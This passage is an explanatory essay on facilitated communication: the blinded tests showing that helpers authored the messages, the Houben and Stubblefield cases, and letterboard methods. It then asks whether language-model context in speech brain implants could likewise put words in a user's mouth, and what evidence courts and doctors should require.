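| No physical support | Cup | No picture | The client can type the word without being touched |
| Support, same picture | Cup | Cup | Typing still works in the test room, but either could be the author |
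| Support, different pictures | Cup | Key | The client is the author, whereas "key" would point to the helper |

Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the answers. In 180 trials, they found no clearly correct response to the client's picture. When both people had the same picture, a right answer could have come from either of them, so it presumably didn't count. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures the helpers had seen, according to the researchers' summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The researchers concluded that the helpers were unknowingly determining what was typed.

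The last row of the table makes the test especially strong. A client might fail to name a cup because of anxiety, distraction or trouble finding words, as supporters of FC have argued, but none of these explains why the client would type "key". Someone hitting letters at random would produce that word about once in 17,576 attempts, so the information had to come from the facilitator, who had seen the key.

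The clients still produced many answers under test conditions, and the researchers also recorded spontaneous FC messages between tasks. The results devastated the helpers, some of whom appeared in *Prisoners of Silence*, a 1993 television documentary about FC.

In a second study from the same year, Eberlin and colleagues tested whether practice would help. They gave 21 autistic people 20 hours of FC training and tested them before and after, with the helpers screened from the questions and pictures. Some helpers reported new abilities in their clients during training, but no client showed unexpected literacy in the tests. Other teams used barriers, earphones and similar methods to separate what the helper and client knew, and got the same result.

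Researchers have since reviewed this literature repeatedly. In a 2001 review, Mostert rejected two studies presented as controlled evidence for FC. In a 2010 review, summarised on the critics' page *Systematic Reviews*, he found that newer writing tended to accept FC even though experiments had largely discredited it.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review by Schlosser and colleagues, considered only experiments when deciding who wrote the messages. Interviews with FC users and analyses of their vocabulary already assume an answer to that question. The review found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, which has good reason to want new ways for people to communicate, commissioned the review.

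In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues then searched for more recent work and found 18 relevant papers, none of which included a new test of authorship. Three of the papers analysed messages from FC users without first checking who had written them, and the other 15 were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The 2018 review therefore adds little to the case against FC, which rests on the earlier experiments, but it shows that supporters had not produced any experiments in reply.

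### How a helper can write without knowing it

The helpers at O.D. Heck were not frauds. The usual explanation for their behavior is the ideomotor effect, in which a thought or expectation produces small muscle movements that the person doesn't feel they are making. The same effect makes the pointer on a Ouija board seem to move by itself.

In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), Burgess and colleagues showed how easily this happens with typing. They taught FC to 40 college students with a commercial training video. Each student then supported the hand of a woman who they had been told was developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was working with the researchers. All 40 students produced messages that they credited at least partly to her, and most gave her all the credit. For 89% of the students, the messages matched information that the researchers had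 given the student, most of which the woman did not have.

Students who produced more of these responses also tended to make stronger unconscious movements when holding a pendulum. Telling students about the controversy over FC made no difference. So a helper who has read the criticism and is sincerely trying not to influence the typing may still be influencing it.

Skeptical Inquirer (2010) describes two experiments by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), who studied why people fail to recognise their own actions. In one, people who were told to answer questions at random still tended to give the right answers, and afterwards denied that their knowledge had influenced them. In the other, a volunteer "helper" and a healthy "communicator" both wore headphones, but only the helper heard the questions. The answers were right more often than chance, and more often for easy questions than for hard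 ones. The difficulty of a question could only have affected the helpers, since the communicators hadn't heard it.

Touch makes the mistake easier. The two hands move together and the helper expects the other person to be moving, so the helper's own small push feels like a response. Wegner's team found that people who believed more strongly in FC were more likely to credit the other person. Some helpers also influenced the typing deliberately. In a 1997 book, Twachtman-Cullen reported that some typed the first letters of a word to get the client started, or finished a sentence because they already had the gist. They could still think of the client as the author.

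Reading the messages did not correct the helpers' belief that the clients were writing them, because the messages came from the helpers themselves and reflected that belief, so a helper who asked the client "Is this really you?" would get a yes.

### Rom Houben

FC is mostly associated with autism, but its most famous later case involved a paralysed man whom doctors had come to regard as locked in. Rom Houben, a Belgian, was 20 when a car crash in 1983 deprived his brain of oxygen. Doctors diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. More than 20 years later Steven Laureys, a neurologist and leading coma expert at the University of Liège, concluded from behavioural tests and brain scans that Houben was conscious.

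His carers then looked for a way to communicate with him. According to Laureys, Houben could at first answer yes-or-no questions by pressing a button with his toes, but spasms made this unreliable. A speech therapist began to support his hand at a touch screen. She believed she could feel him guiding her, and elaborate sentences appeared. The story made news worldwide in November 2009, along with reports that Houben was writing a book.

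Other scientists objected at once. In the videos he typed quickly with one finger while hardly looking at the keyboard, and in some his eyes were closed. His hand was in a brace, so he would have had little sense of where the keys were.

Laureys replied that he had checked. In an interview described in KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked*, he recalled that Houben's first word to him was "key", for the car keys Laureys had just shown him. He told The Times of London that he had shown Houben objects while the two of them were alone. He later accepted that the helper might have been in the room and seen the keys. If she had, the right answer could have come from her, so it wasn't evidence that Houben was the author.

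Laureys tried to repeat the check with the original helper, but whenever he proposed a test, the typed reply was a refusal, such as "You don't trust me". It took a long search to find another helper who would take part, and Houben agreed through her.

On 4 February 2010 two members of SKEPP, a Belgian sceptics' organisation, attended tests at Houben's care home. One of them, Willem Betz, co-wrote the Skeptical Inquirer account. Ordinary conversation through the new helper seemed to go well, with intelligible and sometimes elaborate sentences. While she was out of the room, the testers showed Houben a large printed word and read it aloud several times. She then came back to help him type it, and the result was a real word but the wrong one. The typed answer for a simple drawing was also wrong. When the testers hid the keyboard from the helper partway through a different reply, the typing turned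 to gibberish and soon stopped. Finally, one of Laureys's assistants played words through headphones that only Houben could hear, and he typed none of them correctly.

That month, Laureys presented results from his own team's tests of three patients with brain injuries. Two had failed, including Houben, who failed to name an apple when the helper was out of the room for the first part of the test. Laureys maintained that FC had worked with another patient but would not give the details before publishing them. Without those details, the success is hard to assess, especially after the episode with the car keys.

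None of this shows that Houben was unconscious. Staff had spent two years looking for a movement he could use as a code, with his eyes or any other part of his body, and had found none. If he could hear and understand, he had spent months listening to other people's sentences being attributed to him, with no way to object.

### Accusations and consent

Some messages accused people of crimes. In 1992 a 16-year-old autistic girl, Betsy Wheaton, appeared to report through FC that her father and brother had sexually abused her. Lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to test the method. He showed pictures to the girl and her helper separately, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones. *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that every object named correctly was one the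 helper had seen.

There were many such accusations. KFF Health News notes that they were sometimes made against fathers or others who had been sceptical of FC. *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*, a bibliography kept by opponents of the method, lists a person who spent a year in jail after a false accusation. People who can't speak are sometimes abused, so ignoring every such message would also be dangerous. But an accusation unknowingly written by the helper is not evidence of abuse, and acting on it can separate a child from the people who care for them.

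Anna Stubblefield's case raised the question of whether a person can consent through FC. Stubblefield, an ethics professor at Rutgers University, had trained in FC at Syracuse in 2008. A court found her guilty of sexually assaulting a disabled client she used it with, and in March 2018 she pleaded guilty to criminal sexual contact, as the longer list *Critiques of Facilitated Communication (FC/S2C/RPM)* records. If a helper may be writing every word, a typed "yes" to that helper can't establish consent, even if the helper sincerely believes it came from the client.

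FC also does a less visible, everyday harm by taking up time that the person could spend on a picture system, a speech device or another aid they could control. Slate (2015) reported that a US federal education grant announced in 2012 supported a school programme run in significant part by FC supporters, who by then preferred the name "supported typing".

### Letterboards without touch

In two newer methods, the helper holds up a letterboard and gives prompts while the person points, but does not hold the person's arm. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the Rapid Prompting Method (RPM) with her autistic son Tito and brought it to the United States in 2001. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained under her, founded Spelling to Communicate, a similar method that now has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

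A helper who doesn't touch the person can still influence which letter they choose by moving the board, leaning, speaking or stopping them at the right moment. The New York Times reporter watched Mukhopadhyay work with Ally Betchan, 22. Betchan had spelled "Donna knows" and got stuck. Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped under the board or leaned towards a letter, and the sentence ended "caring hurts". Both founders acknowledge that helpers can steer the answers, but they have refused blinded tests, arguing that these put severely disabled people under stress to satisfy sceptics.

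Supporters' best-known evidence is an eye-tracking study. In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) recorded nine autistic letterboard users, aged 14 to 26, who had been learning the method for at least two years. An assistant read each user a short lesson and asked 24 questions, such as "What's something you've had to wait on?" She held the board but did not touch the user.

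The users took a median of just under a second between letters within a correctly spelled word, and 94% of the letters they chose fitted the word being spelled. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead. Like fluent typists, they paused longer before a new word than within one, and were faster with common letter pairs such as "nt" than with rare ones such as "tn". Jaswal and colleagues argue that a person relying on subtle cues to pick each letter from 26 would be slower and make more mistakes.

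This is good evidence against the idea that the assistant simply moved the board under a passive finger. It is weaker evidence about who chose the words, because the same assistant knew the lesson, asked the questions and held the board for all nine users. If she was cueing, there would also be pauses between words, because she would be thinking one word at a time. A user who had learned common spellings might need only a hint at the start of a word and could then finish it fluently. The accuracy score measures whether the letters made words, which they would no matter who chose the words.

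The researchers could have kept the eye-tracker and had the assistant leave the room while the users heard the lesson. They decided against message-passing tests because, they argued, speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know, while letterboard users mostly train on material the assistant knows. They added that anxiety and a strange setting could make the task even harder. These are fair reasons to let users practise and to discount a few failures, but they don't explain the older FC results, in which clients typed the name of the picture the helper had seen.

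There are almost no results yet from authorship tests of the newer methods. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) found no studies that could establish who writes the messages. The review team found 5,856 published studies that mention these methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. Jaswal objects that the review's criteria excluded eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style. One blinded study, with a mother and her son, reached the point of publication in 2018 and found no evidence of authentic communication. The journal withdrew it after the mother revoked her consent because she felt that people could identify her.

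A few people later learn to type alone. Tito is one, and Mukhopadhyay counts about 15 among the thousands she has trained. Jaswal has met a couple of hundred spellers and says that only a handful can type independently. Their unaided writing is evidence that some nonspeaking autistic people have far more language than others assume. It doesn't show that the letterboard taught them, or who is writing when the others spell with an assistant.

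*The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that was briefly the most popular in the United States in early 2025, presented spellers as telepathic because they could type what only their helper had seen. Wheeler's team got the same result in 1993 and concluded that the helpers were producing the words.

### The position in 2026

Professional bodies have opposed FC since the 1990s, and by 2018 at least 19 organisations had warned against it. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association calls it "a discredited technique that should not be used" in *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM*. British clinical guidelines reproduced in RCSLT's *Facilitated communication* also rule it out for autistic people.

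The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) renewed its opposition to both FC and RPM on 13 May 2026. AAIDD's *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* rightly distinguishes between the two, reporting considerable evidence that helpers write the messages in FC but a lack of evidence that RPM is valid. Schlosser and colleagues want people to stop using the newer methods until independent tests support them. In a June statement, the National Autism Center (2026) called them discredited approaches under new names.

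US federal policy has moved the other way. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed two spellers to the government's autism panel. In April 2026 the panel passed a resolution supporting "robust" communication programmes, with wording from one of the two, Elizabeth Bonker, who wants the government to pay for training in assisted spelling.

Some disability advocates, including the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), also object to the professional statements. ASAN argues that ASHA has told people to presume that no FC or RPM user's words are their own, based on incomplete evidence and without working with self-advocates. This objection is stronger for the untested methods than for FC. It is also strong for people who have learned to type alone, because a general presumption could lead others to dismiss writing that nobody helped with.

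A few researchers in neither camp want to run the tests. David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, who invited Jaswal and colleagues to set out their case in *Autism Research* in January 2026, considers message passing a reasonable method if enough people take part to show whether it works for some and not others. Jaswal and his co-authors, however, wrote that more message-passing studies "are not what we have in mind". Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, worries about underestimating people who understand language and is now running blinded tests of assisted spelling.

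## How far does the comparison with facilitated communication hold?

The comparison appeared in print within about a year of the first implant that decoded whole words. In *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities*, Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues (2022) considered people who might one day testify or consent to treatment through decoded speech. They treated facilitated communication as a warning that well-meaning enthusiasm can lead people to accept an unreliable method. They wrote that word-predicting software would make it harder to know whether a device was passing on the user's own message or producing "something closer to facilitated communication".

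Chandler and colleagues are concerned about whether outsiders can check the decoded text. If an interpreter translates for a witness, anyone else who knows both languages can check the translation. If someone touches icons on a speech device, the people in the room can watch. Nobody can watch a decoder turn voltages into words, and a language model adds another hidden step. They suggested that users accept or reject each sentence with a separate mental task.

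Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) made a fuller argument about speech devices in general in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*. They used casuistry, which judges a new ethical case by comparing it with a settled one. The settled case is FC, and the new case is a device whose language model takes its prompts from another person or from the device itself. If the new case shares the feature that made FC unacceptable, the same judgement should apply.

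To illustrate this, they had ChatGPT play a device that answers the other speaker with no input from its user. The other speaker complains about the rain and mentions going out on Friday, and the device replies that the plans sound exciting. When told about a pub crawl with a quiz, it says this sounds like a great time and asks about the choice of pubs. The conversation reads well, and the other speaker would reasonably expect the user to come on Friday, but the user had no part in the replies and may dislike pubs.

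In a second simulation, ChatGPT received a short profile of a woman from Mansfield, England, who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. It produced a new remark each time the user typed "next". One remark praised the team's recent form, an opinion not in the profile. A relative or therapist could write such a profile from their own idea of the person, and the device would then express that idea in the first person.

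Neither simulation involved a disabled user or a working device, so they show what an aid could do, not what existing aids do. Griffiths and colleagues don't think every device with a language model becomes "techno-FC", and they accept that the models could bring benefits. They also stress that AAC users and listeners often work out a message together. A listener who guesses the end of a sentence fills a gap, as a language model does, but everyone can tell it is a guess and the user can reject it.

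The argument applies to an implant only to the extent that the software can produce a message without the user. T15 tries to say every word, so the argument applies much less to his system than to the device in the pub conversation.

### What a decoder and a helper have in common

The facilitator in facilitated communication (FC) and the language model in a speech implant system both come between the user and the listener, and both produce fluent language, so the text can stay fluent as the user's signal gets worse. FC was the extreme case, in which the messages were articulate although the client made no detectable contribution to them.

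This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In the headphone experiment that Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow report in *Clever Hands*, only the student "helpers" heard the questions. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly on their partners' behalf. On average they gave the partner 36% of the credit, and every student gave at least some.

Participants who believed more strongly in facilitated communication gave their partner more credit for the answers, but they didn't get more answers right. Wegner and colleagues concluded that producing an answer and deciding who produced it are separate processes. Similarly, with an implant, a family's confidence that a sentence came from the user may depend on what they have heard about the technology and have little to do with how strong the signal was when the sentence was decoded.

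### What researchers can do with a decoder that they can't do with a helper

A helper can't set aside what they know. When Wegner and colleagues offered students money to answer questions at random, the students thought they had done better at it, but they still got 64% right, compared with 60% for students who weren't offered money.

Researchers can remove a language model, or change its weight, and decode the same recording again. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded letters from electrodes inside the cortex without an external language model. They got 23.8% of the characters wrong, mostly because the system put the breaks between words in the wrong places. If errors were independent, only about one five-letter word in four would be correct, so few people would want to use such text. It is still far more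 accurate than anything a system could produce without information from the brain. The network had presumably learned some English spelling from its training sentences, so even this test does not remove every influence of ordinary English.

Researchers have also tested implants by comparing the decoded text with sentences they knew in advance, and the implants did well. FC failed as soon as researchers tested it in a similar way.

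Most implant users can read the output and object to it. T15 told Card and colleagues that if a sentence is "completely hot garbage" he marks it incorrect without trying to fix it. Because he does this with his eyes, the check is more independent than the second brain signal that Chandler and colleagues proposed. He also has a head-controlled mouse and people who can interpret his speech. FC clients usually had no way except typing to say that a message wasn't theirs, and any typed objection would have gone through the same helper.

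T15 doesn't always use this check. He estimates that he turns off the rating screen three or four times a week, because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He thinks this affects less than 1% of his sentences, but some of those are likely to be urgent.

The users' histories also differ. The people in the main implant studies had spoken for years before a stroke or ALS, so nobody had to assume a hidden command of language, an assumption FC often depended on. Chandler and colleagues caution that speech implants may not suit people who have never spoken or whose difficulties go beyond movement. If researchers tried implants in those groups, this difference from FC would largely disappear.

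### The helper knew the answer

In the picture tests, a helper who had seen a key typed "key" while the client was looking at something else. A plain language model could make that mistake only by chance, because its only information is about which words usually follow others, not about the room, the picture or the question. It can replace an unusual word with a common one, but it can't supply the particular fact a listener is waiting for.

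This is the most important difference between a helper and a plain language model, and developers are reducing it. The more information a model receives about the conversation, the more it resembles a helper who has been listening. In an invented example, a user is trying to say "key", the neural evidence favours "key" over "tea" by 5 to 1, and the prior has its full weight (α = 1).

| What the model has to go on | Prior odds | Combined odds | Output |
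|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English only | Even | 5 to 1 for "key" | "key" |
| The user's last sentence, about a locked drawer | 50 to 1 for "key" | 250 to 1 for "key" | "key" |
| A nurse's question, "What would you like to drink?" | 50 to 1 for "tea" | 10 to 1 for "tea" | "tea" |

Context helps preserve the right answer in the second row but replaces it with a wrong one in the third. Most replies fit the question, so a model given the question would probably make fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes would be harder to notice. Without context, a wrong word often sounds odd in the conversation, and the listener asks about it. In the third row, the nurse gets an answer she was expecting, so she goes to put the kettle on without questioning it.

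### Implants that already use context

Since day 361 after T15's surgery, his system's language model has used his recently decoded sentences to help choose the best-fitting candidate for the current one, according to the supplement to Card and colleagues' paper. The model therefore had information about the topic during much of his recorded daily use.

This is a mild form of context. It consists of T15's own sentences, or at least the system's version of them, and as described it does not include what other people say to him. The model can only choose among existing candidates, so it can't introduce a word just because the topic suggests it. A wrongly decoded sentence could still make an error in the next one more likely if he leaves it uncorrected.

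An earlier experiment used the other speaker's question. *Real-time decoding of question-and-answer speech dialogue using human cortical activity* (Moses, Leonard and colleagues, 2019) describes three epilepsy patients who could speak normally and had electrodes on the brain's surface for medical reasons. The patients heard one of nine questions, chose an answer from a list on a screen and said it aloud. There were 24 possible answers in all. The software identified both the question and the answer from brain activity.

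Each question had its own set of valid answers. For example, the valid answers to "How is your room currently?" were "bright", "dark", "hot", "cold" and "fine". For each question, the software gave the valid answers equal prior probability and all others zero, then weighted the sets by how likely each question was. This significantly improved answer decoding for all three patients. At best, the system got 61% of answers right, compared with 7% by chance.

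Under this rule, context can also exclude the answer a person actually gives. The question "From 0 to 10, how much pain are you in?" allowed only numbers. If a patient had answered "fine" and the software had correctly identified the question with high confidence, it would have output a number, most likely "five" or "nine", because both share most of their sounds with "fine". A doctor would then have read that a patient with no pain was in moderate or severe pain.

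The patients chose from the answers on the screen, so the context could favor the wrong answers only when the software misidentified the question. Moses and colleagues therefore showed that context helps when it is relevant, but they did not test what happens when a person says something the context doesn't allow.

A language model given the other speaker's question would help most with short replies, but it could also alter them the most. T15 told the researchers that sentences of about three words or fewer are harder for his decoder, which works much better with more context. A one-word reply gives the decoder little neural evidence and no neighbouring words to compare it with.

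Higher accuracy wouldn't settle whether this was happening. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) separates tracking the context from decoding individual words, because a system can score well with little information about the words themselves. An implant that picked up only the topic could likewise look accurate in predictable conversations.

### Why a copy task is already a message-passing test

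In a copy task, the user sees a sentence that the language model doesn't receive, just as an FC client can be shown a picture that the helper doesn't see. If the right sentence appears, the information must have come through the electrodes, because the rest of the system didn't have it. T15's results, with over 99% of words correct, are therefore strong evidence that he, not the language model, was the source of those sentences.

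The reasoning holds only if the language model has no information about the prompt. One Chinese study failed this condition because its model's training text included the test sentences. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that some decoders on the public benchmarks use language models adapted to benchmark text. This is legitimate if the developers leave out the test sentences, but the model still has partial information about the prompts, like a helper who has seen the other cards in the pack. A feature that uses recent sentences could also leak information if the prompts come in order from a single conversation.

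A different problem is that some of the signal in a copy task could come from reading the prompt. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that the speech motor cortex also represents words that a person silently reads or hears. The decoded words would still have come from the user's brain and not from the model, but reading a sentence is not the same as trying to say it. Using a picture as the prompt would remove the reading, though the user might still silently name the picture.

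The bigger limitation is that an ordinary copy task never gives the language model misleading information about the answer. In tests of facilitated communication, the strongest evidence of who was writing the messages came from trials in which the client and helper saw different pictures. Implants need an equivalent test, especially once they use the conversation as context.

### A test with misleading context

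Such a test needs ten pictures and a system that accepts context. The researchers and the user first agree on a name for each picture, so that "mug" doesn't count as a failure to say "cup". On each trial, a computer picks a picture at random and shows it only to the user, who tries to say, for example, "I can see a key". The language model receives a few lines of invented conversation that suggest one of the other nine pictures. To suggest the cup, for example, two people might discuss whether to have tea. The user doesn't see these lines, because they might make him think of tea. Someone who doesn't know which picture was shown or which was suggested writes down what the system produces.

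The researchers would also have to keep the answer from the device and from anyone helping the user. Houben's apparent success with the car keys was worthless as evidence because his helper may have seen them, and a device with a microphone could pick up a researcher saying "key". The researchers should also pause any background retraining so that the system doesn't learn from earlier trials.

Suppose the brain recording contributes nothing and the system names one of the ten pictures at random. It will be right on one trial in ten, or two in 20 on average. The chance of doing much better is:

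P(6 or more right) = Σ from k = 6 to 20 of C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k) ≈ 0.011

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 20 trials are right. Random guessing would get six or more right about 1.1% of the time. A system that always avoided the picture in the conversation and guessed among the other nine would get six or more right about 1.8% of the time. A system that always chose the picture in the conversation would get none right.

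Six right answers out of 20 would show that some information was getting through, but not that the system was fit to use. T15's system would presumably get nearly all 20 right.

The wrong answers are also informative, provided the researchers add trials with no conversation and trials in which the conversation suggests the correct picture. The table lists the most common output under each condition.

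| No context | Correct context | Misleading context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's picture | User's picture | User's picture | The brain recording determines the word |
| User's picture | User's picture | Picture in the conversation | The signal is good, but the context outweighs it |
| Words that sound like the user's picture | User's picture | Words that sound like the user's picture | The signal is noisy, and context helps without taking over |
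| Unrelated words | User's picture | Picture in the conversation | The model is supplying the answer, as FC helpers did |

The answer is right in every row when the context is correct, so a demonstration in which the model already has the relevant context shows very little. The second and fourth rows look the same when the context is misleading, but they call for different responses. In the second, developers could give the context less weight. Doing that in the fourth would only turn a fluent wrong answer into nonsense, so the user would need a better signal or a different aid.

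The pictures should suit the system being tested. A system that picks from a list of candidates, as T15's does, is unlikely to change "key" to "umbrella", because the words sound so different that "umbrella" may never be a candidate. Its test should therefore include similar-sounding pairs, such as "key" and "pea". A model that can write any sentence could produce "umbrella" from the conversation alone, so its test should also include pairs that sound nothing alike.

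The user should rate each answer before anyone reveals the picture. This would show how many of the mistakes caused by context the user misses. A system that sometimes writes "tea" for "key" is much safer if the user rejects the wrong word every time.

Twenty trials are enough to detect a system that mostly follows the context, but not one that does so only occasionally. Even if the picture in the conversation never appeared in the output during those trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 trials without such an error. T15 could probably complete that many in a few copy sessions, but they could exhaust a user with a weaker signal.

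The test doesn't measure an everyday error rate, because real conversations seldom mislead a model so thoroughly. But people do change the subject, refuse what they are offered and give unexpected answers, and an aid that works only when they are predictable would fail at those moments.

### Has anyone tried it?

No published study of a speech implant appears to have paired a picture shown to the user with misleading context in this way. The 2019 question-and-answer experiment had the necessary parts but used only answers that fitted the questions. The MAS-BIT researchers did nearly the reverse by swapping the brain recording and keeping the draft sentences, so their result doesn't show how the system would respond to a misleading conversation.

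Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend a design that would make the test easier. It would keep the neural evidence, the contextual prior and the rule for deciding what to display separate, so that researchers can examine what each contributes. They also call for counterfactual tests, which change one input and measure the effect on the output. With separate parts, a researcher could replace the conversation without changing anything else.

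A first version of this test could use the public recordings from T12 and T15, which include many attempts at known sentences, so it wouldn't need new sessions with users. Researchers could keep some of these attempts out of the training data, decode them with no context, and then decode them again with a conversation that suggests a similar-sounding but wrong word. This would show how often misleading context changes a word that the system had decoded correctly, though it wouldn't remove the effect of reading the prompt.

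## What evidence should a court or a doctor ask for?

A test with misleading context would show how a device performs over many trials, but a judge or a doctor usually has to decide about one sentence, such as an accusation or a refusal of surgery. Chandler and colleagues want developers to design for these situations from the start, not only for everyday talk.

### Why a good error rate can still be too high

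In conversation a wrong word is cheap, because the listener can ask and the user can try again. Nobody can ask the author of a will after the funeral. A simple rule for when to act on a decoded sentence is:

act if P(right) ÷ P(wrong) > cost of acting on a wrong sentence ÷ cost of ignoring a right one

If the decoded text is a request for tea, bringing an unwanted cup is about as bad as failing to bring a wanted one, so the text only needs to be more likely right than wrong. Suppose the text is a request to stop life support, and the doctor judges that switching off a ventilator by mistake is 1,000 times worse than leaving it on for another day against the patient's wishes. The odds that the text is right must then be better than 1,000 to 1.

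T15's decoder got 2.5% of words wrong in the copy task, which gives odds of 39 to 1 that any one word is right. At the roughly 10% error rate estimated for his daily use, the odds are 9 to 1. A separate eye signal that is right 95% of the time would multiply these odds by 19, to 741 to 1 and 171 to 1, which are still too low. A second eye confirmation on another day would raise them to about 14,000 to 1 and 3,200 to 1, provided its errors were independent of the first's. The real odds are probably better, since most wrong words don't turn a refusal into a request, but nobody seems to have published how often decoders make that error.

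Waiting can also harm the patient. In an emergency, the effects of a day's delay may be as irreversible as those of the operation, and the doctor may have to act on weaker evidence.

### Byndom v. State

The closest precedent that Chandler and colleagues discuss involves an older speech device. In 1998 a 25-year-old Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy and an intellectual disability, who could not speak, told a visiting nurse that a man had raped her. She answered yes-or-no questions and typed "Charles" on a Dynavox, a computer that speaks typed words or phrases linked to icons. A doctor found an injury she could not have caused herself. Prosecutors charged Gregory Charles Byndom, whose girlfriend was paid by the state to help care for the woman.

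Before the trial, the woman used yes-or-no answers to choose phrases she might need in court, and a speech pathologist programmed them into the device. The defence called the phrases hearsay (roughly, an out-of-court statement offered as proof) because another person had prepared them. After a muddled argument about printouts of the screens, the trial judge limited her to the device's "yes" and "no". During cross-examination he let her use the whole device again, as long as the jury could not see the icons on a projection screen behind her. The defence still asked mostly yes-or-no questions. The jury convicted Byndom, and he received a 20-year sentence.

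In *Byndom v. State* (2001), the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld the conviction. It found that the woman was competent to testify even without the full device, and that the defence could not complain about a limit it had asked for. It also approved of the judge's change of mind, reasoning that the device was not hearsay when she could reply directly with "an answer only she could choose". The prosecution wanted a ruling that the original restriction was wrong, but the court did not decide that point because the prosecution filed its appeal too late.

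In Arkansas, being unable to speak does not disqualify a witness who can communicate in another way. The court also separated competence, which allows a witness to testify, from the reliability of the testimony, which the jury judges.

*Byndom* does not settle how courts should treat decoded speech. A Dynavox icon produces the same phrase every time, and an observer can see which icon the witness touches. A speech implant's software picks the most likely sentence, so the user has not chosen the output in the sense the court meant. If the user then approves the sentence with an eye movement, the court's reasoning fits better, though the user may have overlooked a wrong word. A judge might also treat the decoder as a scientific method and want expert evidence that it works before the jury hears its output, an issue on which *Byndom* gives no guidance.

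Small errors matter especially in a trial. Chandler and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling, *R. v. W.H.*, that decisions "may turn on a phrase, a nuance of language, an inflection". A decoder that replaces an odd phrase with a common one could remove the detail a lawyer would have asked about.

### Consent takes more than the right words

Doctors usually assess whether a patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for them, reason about it and communicate a choice. An implant directly helps only with communication, but nobody can assess the other three abilities without it. Chandler and colleagues warn against confusing the ability to communicate with those other abilities, since a person may have made a choice they cannot communicate.

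In Bernat's view, yes-or-no answers by eye movement are inadequate for a decision such as stopping life-sustaining treatment, which requires detailed and repeated discussion. A speech implant could make that discussion possible, though each sentence would carry more risk of error than a yes-or-no answer. The two methods work better together because the patient can explain his reasons through the implant and then give the final decision with his eyes.

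A doctor might also ask the patient to describe the operation in his own words. If the language model is given the doctor's question, a textbook description is weak evidence of understanding, because the model might favour the same words. A reason for his decision that only the patient would give, such as wanting to be at a particular wedding in May, is stronger evidence.

In Canada, assisted dying and living kidney donation both require the person's own consent, and a doctor who acts on legally invalid consent commits a crime. Chandler and colleagues explain that a mistaken belief in consent is often a defence only if the doctor took reasonable steps to check. It is still unclear what steps would count as reasonable for decoded speech.

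### One question, six safeguards

In an invented case, a man with ALS has to decide whether to have a tracheostomy, an operation that opens the windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for him. He tries to say "I don't want it", but the screen shows "I do want it". The table lists what each safeguard could do for him, inferred from how decoders fail rather than from a trial.

| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Burden on the user |
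|---|---|---|
| Ask again in different words | A confusion between two particular words, such as "do" and "don't" | More sentences to attempt and check, and a hint that his first answer was unwelcome |
| Reverse what "yes" and "no" mean | A system that leans towards one answer | Close attention, which is hard when he is tired |
| Spell the answer | A word replaced by a more common one | Slow, tiring work |
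| Lower or remove the language model | Words that the model supplied | Little, if an engineer reprocesses a saved recording |
| Confirm with the eyes | Any wrong text that he notices | A few seconds, but he needs reliable eye control |
| Keep the raw decoder output | A mistake that somebody questions later | Less privacy |

To reverse the answers, the doctor first asks "Do you want the operation?" and later "Should we cancel the operation?" A decoder stuck on "yes" contradicts itself immediately. A decoder giving random answers takes longer to expose. With *n* pairs of questions, the chance that all the answers happen to support the same choice is:

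P(consistent by luck) = 2 × (1/2)^(2n)

That is 50% for one pair, about 3% for three and 0.2% for five. But five pairs means ten questions about the same operation, which is a lot to ask of a man who is short of breath.

Different wordings help most if they use different sounds. "I want to stay as I am" does not depend on the "n't" that the decoder missed the first time. But neither wording protects him if the language model receives the doctor's question as input and its prior favours agreement in every version.

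Spelling makes many errors visible as misspellings. Some spelling systems have a language model that corrects the letters, and the doctor would want that switched off. Typing by gaze is even better, if the man can do it, because it doesn't involve the implant.

Decoding everything without the language model could produce text too garbled to use. An engineer could instead compare the neural scores of just the two sentences in dispute. If "I don't want it" scores better while the screen shows "I do want it", the doctor has good reason to ask again. The doctor shouldn't overrule the text on that basis alone, because a noisy signal can also make the wrong word score better.

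The eye confirmation and the saved recording take the least effort from the patient, so a doctor could start with those and add the others if the answers conflict. A few copy-task sentences containing "do" and "don't", tried on the same day, would also show whether the decoder can currently tell the two words apart. Results from the month after surgery are a poor substitute for this test. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, reports that many implants fail after the first year, often because of degraded signals or battery problems. T15's arrays lasted longer, but a doctor cannot assume that every patient's will.

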